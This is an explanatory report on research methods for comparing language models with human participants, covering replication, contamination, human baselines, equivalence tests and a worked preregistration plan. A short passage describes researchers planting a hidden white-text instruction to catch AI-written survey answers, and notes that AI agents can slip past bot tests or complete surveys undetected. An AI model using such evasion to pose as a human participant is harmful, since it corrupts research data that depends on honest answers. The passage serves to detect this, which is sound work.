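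A more recent case involved four rounds of experiments. In 2007, researchers reported that infants who watched a puppet climb a hill preferred a second puppet that helped it up to one that pushed it down. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When the climber bounced in both kinds of scene, infants chose the two puppets equally often. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal less clear. In 2024, a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell considers this kind of exchange common in psychology but rare in AI research.

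Controls for language models are often items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Strachan and colleagues used a test about faux pas, in which a character says something hurtful without knowing a key fact. LLaMA2-70B did better on it than people or GPT-4. According to Lin, this was because the model tended to answer that the character didn't know. When Strachan and colleagues added stories that implied the character did know, the model didn't change its answers.

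A researcher can reduce contamination by writing new items and testing reworded versions of the same item. A model that does much better on one of two equivalent wordings may be recalling text. People should answer the new versions too, because the new wording may be harder for everyone. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems on ten human cognitive abilities, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer private test items checked by an independent organisation. In most of the disputes described so far, critics looked for faults in the published materials, which other researchers can't do with private items. A team could make this possible by keeping the items private until the study ends and then publishing them.

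Changing one detail in an experiment may lead a model to infer other changes that the researcher did not intend. Lin describes a study that varied the price of a product. When the price was $8 instead of $5, the model inferred that competitors' prices and the rest of the market had changed too. Simulated demand rose with the price at first, which makes little economic sense.

### Unequal conditions can lower either score

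Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, comes close. Its human participants read the same instructions as the models and chose from the same three actions, but they pressed buttons while the models wrote their choices in a structured format.

Unequal conditions can make a model look worse than it is. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that the distinction between performance and competence also matters when researchers compare machines with people. Andrew Lampinen later found an example in research on sentences with several nested clauses, where people had received instructions and training but the models had received no examples. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had.

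The question's format can also hide an ability. GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test when asked whether the character knew the key fact, because it didn't commit to an answer without certainty. It did well when asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know. Lin also describes a dispute over reasoning models and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between pegs. Critics argued that some of the reported failures occurred because the full solution was longer than the answer was allowed to be.

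Mitchell reports that accuracy alone misrepresented how well models understood a set of visual puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When models produced the right grid from a text version of the puzzle, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people, so accuracy overstated their understanding. Accuracy understated it when models worked from images, because they sometimes stated the right rule but couldn't apply it, for instance when they misjudged the size of the grid.

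Test conditions can also lower people's scores. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 models on questions about images. People answered 66.9% of questions correctly when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people when viewing time was limited, but only six did when it was not.

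Even with the better procedure, people scored only 60.6% on one set of questions about small details in large images, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. The figures aren't directly comparable because Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and gave only two options for each, but fewer options should have made the task easier. They suggest that some details were too small to see at a fixed size on the screen. They recommend letting people zoom in on such images, or stating that the display limited the human score.

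Tools are harder to match. Burnell and colleagues argue for testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because people will use it that way and developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, which is awkward, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The dispute over GPT-4 and counting depended on whether tools should be included. A researcher can avoid such a dispute by testing the model with and without the tool and stating which result bears on the claim.

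### What a sound human baseline needs

Many comparisons have no adequate human baseline. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced tests of image understanding. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of people tested. Only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

A human average describes only the kind of people who were recruited. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *GAIN* recruited people aged 23 or over with work experience, which suits a test about decisions at work. Neither choice is right for every study, but a paper has to name the population its claim covers. Scores can differ between groups, as they did between students and online workers in the analogy studies.

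The number of people tested matters because individuals differ. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a test of implied meaning in Slovene, found that people averaged about 85%, with a standard deviation of up to 16 points among individuals on one type of question. *TASE* (2025), a test of how models handle the characters and structure of text, based its human standard on three native speakers for each language. If speakers' scores on that test also had a standard deviation of 16 points, the average of three speakers would have a standard error of 9.2 points, and its 95% confidence interval would extend about 40 points either way. *TASE* checked that its sample of 200 items represented the full set, but that check can't show whether three people represent all speakers.

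A report should include the spread of human scores as well as their mean. Burnell and colleagues suggest stating the percentage of people the system outperforms. A model that scores 85% might be at the middle of the human distribution on one test and above nearly everyone on another. Results for each item are also useful, because models and people with similar totals could make quite different errors. In the image study, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong, and missed others that most people got right.

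Participants need a reason to try. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 people £15 an hour. A bonus for correct answers might encourage participants to try harder, but it would also give them a reason to ask a chatbot. Attention checks can identify people who aren't reading. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told participants which action to choose. Unlike the comprehension questions in the first false-belief study, this kind of check is unlikely to exclude people who are trying.

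### Keeping AI out of the human group

If participants use a language model to answer, the researcher is comparing one model with another. This makes the human answers look more like the model's and biases the study towards concluding that humans and models match.

Researchers dispute how many participants in online studies use AI to answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of people in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI, but some of the answers obviously came from a chatbot. For the main study, the team added two tests for bots, blocked pasting, and included an instruction in white text that people couldn't see but software could read. Only 1.6% of participants followed the hidden instruction,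 and 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Some participants who passed all the checks still gave identical, nonsensical answers.

A study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies appeared to come from software, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could complete surveys without detection, objected that outsiders can't test the tool. In Prolific's own trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys that chatbots had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had. The trial provides no evidence on whether the tool detects participants who ask a chatbot for only a few answers.

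The flagged responses were poor, so they probably came from older automated programs. Dishonest people are also a problem. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found networks of people who buy and sell worker accounts and complete surveys in languages they barely speak.

Random answering and chatbot use can make a human average too low or too high. Suppose genuine participants score 75% on a yes-or-no test. If 16% of the sample answered at random, the average would fall by 4 percentage points. If 5% used a chatbot that scores 95%, it would rise by 1 point.

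Rilla and colleagues recommend combining several measures, because each has a weakness. For example, an AI agent can hand control back to a person at a bot test, and a vision model can read instructions shown as an image. Supervised laboratory sessions are probably the most reliable protection for a small study, though they make it harder to recruit a varied sample. The study that paid £15 an hour also disabled copying and pasting, but it allowed participants some use of AI tools. That may suit its purpose, but its results can't serve as a baseline for people working without AI.

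### When two scores count as equal

As the dispute over GPT-4 and counting showed, finding no significant difference does not establish that a model matches people. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. If D is the model's average minus the human average, SE is the standard error of D and M is the margin, both of these conditions must hold:

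(D + M) / SE > 1.645

(M − D) / SE > 1.645

The figure 1.645 gives each of the two tests a 5% error rate in a large sample. The conditions are met exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −M and M. The table shows four invented results with a margin of 5 percentage points.

| Difference | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Conclusion |
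|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | −6.9 to 12.9 | No | Unclear |
| 1 | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | Equivalent |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Equivalent, with a small difference |
| 9 | 2 | 5.7 to 12.3 | Yes | Different by more than the margin |

Many papers would report the results in the top two rows as "no significant difference", but only one of these results supports the claim that the scores match.

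Whether two scores count as equivalent depends on the margin. With a margin of 20 points, a model that scored 79% could count as equivalent to people who scored 62%. The researcher therefore has to choose the margin before seeing the data and justify it.

### Judging a replication when the answers vary

An exact match is too strict a standard for replicating a language model study, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose comparing distributions of results. A replication succeeds if its average, its spread and the number of items whose answers change all fall within margins the researchers set in advance.

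They suggest, as an example, a margin of two standard deviations either side of the original average. This can be a poor choice when a model's scores hardly vary. In one of their labelling tasks, three runs of the open-weight model Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The standard deviation is about 0.001, so a replication that scored 0.516 would fail, even though the difference is too small to matter. If the original scores had varied widely, almost any replication would pass. A margin based on the smallest difference that matters avoids both problems.

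A comparison needs to check separately whether humans and models agree on individual items, since they can have the same average score but make different errors. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also point out that a stable result can be consistently wrong.

Human results also vary between replications. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera criticise an earlier study for comparing several models with a single pool of human coders, which made the people look more stable. A fair test of stability would compare several models with several groups of people.

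### Archives, dated versions and open weights

Later researchers can check a study only if its materials are preserved. Lin recommends using a public repository to store every prompt exactly as sent, the complete unprocessed replies, the dates and settings, and the code. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that online code repositories can change or disappear, so researchers should archive a fixed copy with a permanent identifier. They also warn against using model names that end in "latest", which a company can redirect to a new version without notice.

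Archived replies can't cover new items or wordings, so researchers also need to keep a copy of an open-weight model. The usual objection is that such models may not represent the strongest systems, especially if a research group can run only the smaller ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera find models with 20 to 40 billion parameters the best compromise, since models with 70 billion or more are expensive to run locally. A finding about a model of that size could be repeatable and still be weak evidence about the systems most people use.

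Stronger models don't always give better answers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera used several models to label political texts and compared the results with those from expert labels. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came closest to the experts. In another, on uncivil messages by members of the US Congress, labels from both open and proprietary chat models reversed the estimated difference between the parties. Both were labelling tasks, so they show only that neither openness nor general strength guarantees a good result.

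There is good reason to test both a proprietary model and an open-weight one. The proprietary model shows what a leading system can do now. Later researchers can repeat the study on the same open-weight model, and if its score changes, they know to look for a difference in the procedure.

### Reporting checklists

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026), lists 14 details that studies using language models should report. In a preregistered process, 68 experts rated possible items and 80 later voted on a revised list. An item needed more than two thirds of the votes to be included. Many of the chosen items, such as the model version, prompts and settings, are also in Vaccaro's template. The checklist also covers how the model was accessed, whether it had any memory between sessions,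 how people checked its output, and funding or other competing interests.

Two items that would have helped in many of the earlier disputes did not get enough votes and are now optional. One covers the risk that the model has seen the test materials, and the other covers comparison with other models. None of the 14 items covers how researchers recruited or tested a human comparison group.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' knowledge of chemistry and biology, covers the human half better. Its list includes the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources the participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. A report on a human-versus-model study would need the items on both lists. A complete report lets readers find a study's faults, though it doesn't make the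 study sound.

### A worked plan

Suppose a paper reports that a model, M, is as good as adults at judging what a speaker knew. The researchers gave 20 short stories to 40 people and ran M on the same stories 100 times with one prompt. M averaged 78% and people 75%, with no significant difference. If the standard deviation was 16 points across people and 5 across runs, the 90% confidence interval for the difference would be about −1 to 7 points. The study therefore can't rule out that M is better by more than 5 points, or one story in 20.

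A second team could preregister the following replication, using a template such as Vaccaro's.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The same dated version of M scores within 5 points of the average for adults in one country on 20 new stories |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 points, or one story in 20 |
| Items | 20 new stories, which no model sees before registration. The speaker knew the key fact in ten and did not in ten. A separate block repeats the original 20 |
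| Prompts | Ten equivalent wordings, including the original, each with the same two solved examples. Every story has two answers: the speaker more likely knew, or more likely did not |
| Models | M for the main test, with 50 runs of each wording. An open-weight model and a leading current model for description only |
| People | 200 adults after exclusions, with 20 for each wording, recruited to match the population by age, sex and education, at a flat rate of pay |
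| Conditions | Each person and each run answers in one session, with the stories in random order. No outside tools. M may write out its reasoning, since people can think before they answer |
| Exclusions | People who fail two of three attention checks, paste text or report using AI. The team pays them anyway, so that they have less reason to lie. Blank and unreadable answers count as wrong for people and for M |
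| Analysis | An equivalence test on the new stories, with standard errors that allow for differences among people, wordings and runs. The team also reports the result without the exclusions |
| Decision rule | M matches people if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. It does not if the interval lies entirely outside that range. Otherwise the question stays open |

If the company withdraws M before the study begins, the team will test its successor and report the result as a test of a new model. The team also keeps to its 5-point margin when comparing M's new score on the original stories with the published 78%.

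The team calculates the sample size from the margin, aiming for a 90% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference is zero. The calculation uses 1.645 twice, once as the threshold for each test and once to give the 90% chance.

Largest acceptable standard error = 5 / (1.645 + 1.645) = 1.52

Largest acceptable variance = 1.52² = 2.31

The team assumes that the gap between M and people varies among equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that scores on repeated runs of one wording have a standard deviation of 5. The variance formula from the start of the report then gives M's share of the error:

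Variance from ten wordings = 3² / 10 = 0.90

Variance from 500 runs = 5² / 500 = 0.05

Variance left for people = 2.31 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 1.36

For people's scores, the team assumes a standard deviation of 16 points, the largest figure in the Slovene study.

People needed = 16² / 1.36 = 188.2, rounded up to 189

Ten wordings give only a rough estimate of how much wording matters, so the real threshold is about 1.68, not 1.645. Increasing the sample to 200 makes up for this. If the exclusions remove 15% of participants, the team has to recruit 200 / 0.85, or 236 people.

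With a single wording, no number of people would be enough, because the variance from wording alone would be 9, almost four times the permitted total. If human scores had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 16, the team would need about 295 people before adjusting for having few wordings. If M were truly 2 points better than people, the chance of showing equivalence would fall from 90% to about 63%, even though the difference is well within the margin.

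The claim covers only these 20 stories. Suppose the gap between M and people had a standard deviation of 20 points across stories. To claim a match on all stories of this kind, the team would need at least 174 stories (20² / 2.31), even with unlimited people, wordings and runs.

With 200 people, the standard error should be about 1.5 points and the 90% confidence interval should extend about 2.5 points either way. If M scored 1.5 points higher than people, the interval would run from −1 to 4, and the team would conclude that the scores match. If M scored 3.5 points higher, the interval would run from 1 to 6. The difference would be statistically significant on a conventional test, but the team could not say whether it was large enough to matter.

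The original stories provide a check for contamination. If M scored much lower on the new stories than on the original ones while people did equally well on both, M's training data probably included the original stories or similar text.

The team also registers a condition for interpreting a match between M's average score and the human average. M could score 95% on stories in which the speaker did not know the fact and 60% on stories in which the speaker did. Its average of 77.5% might match the human average, but M would have a strong tendency to answer "did not know", as LLaMA2-70B did on the faux pas test. If the gap between the two kinds of story is at least 20 points larger for M than for people, the team will therefore report that the averages match but will not conclude that M judges speakers' knowledge as well as people do.
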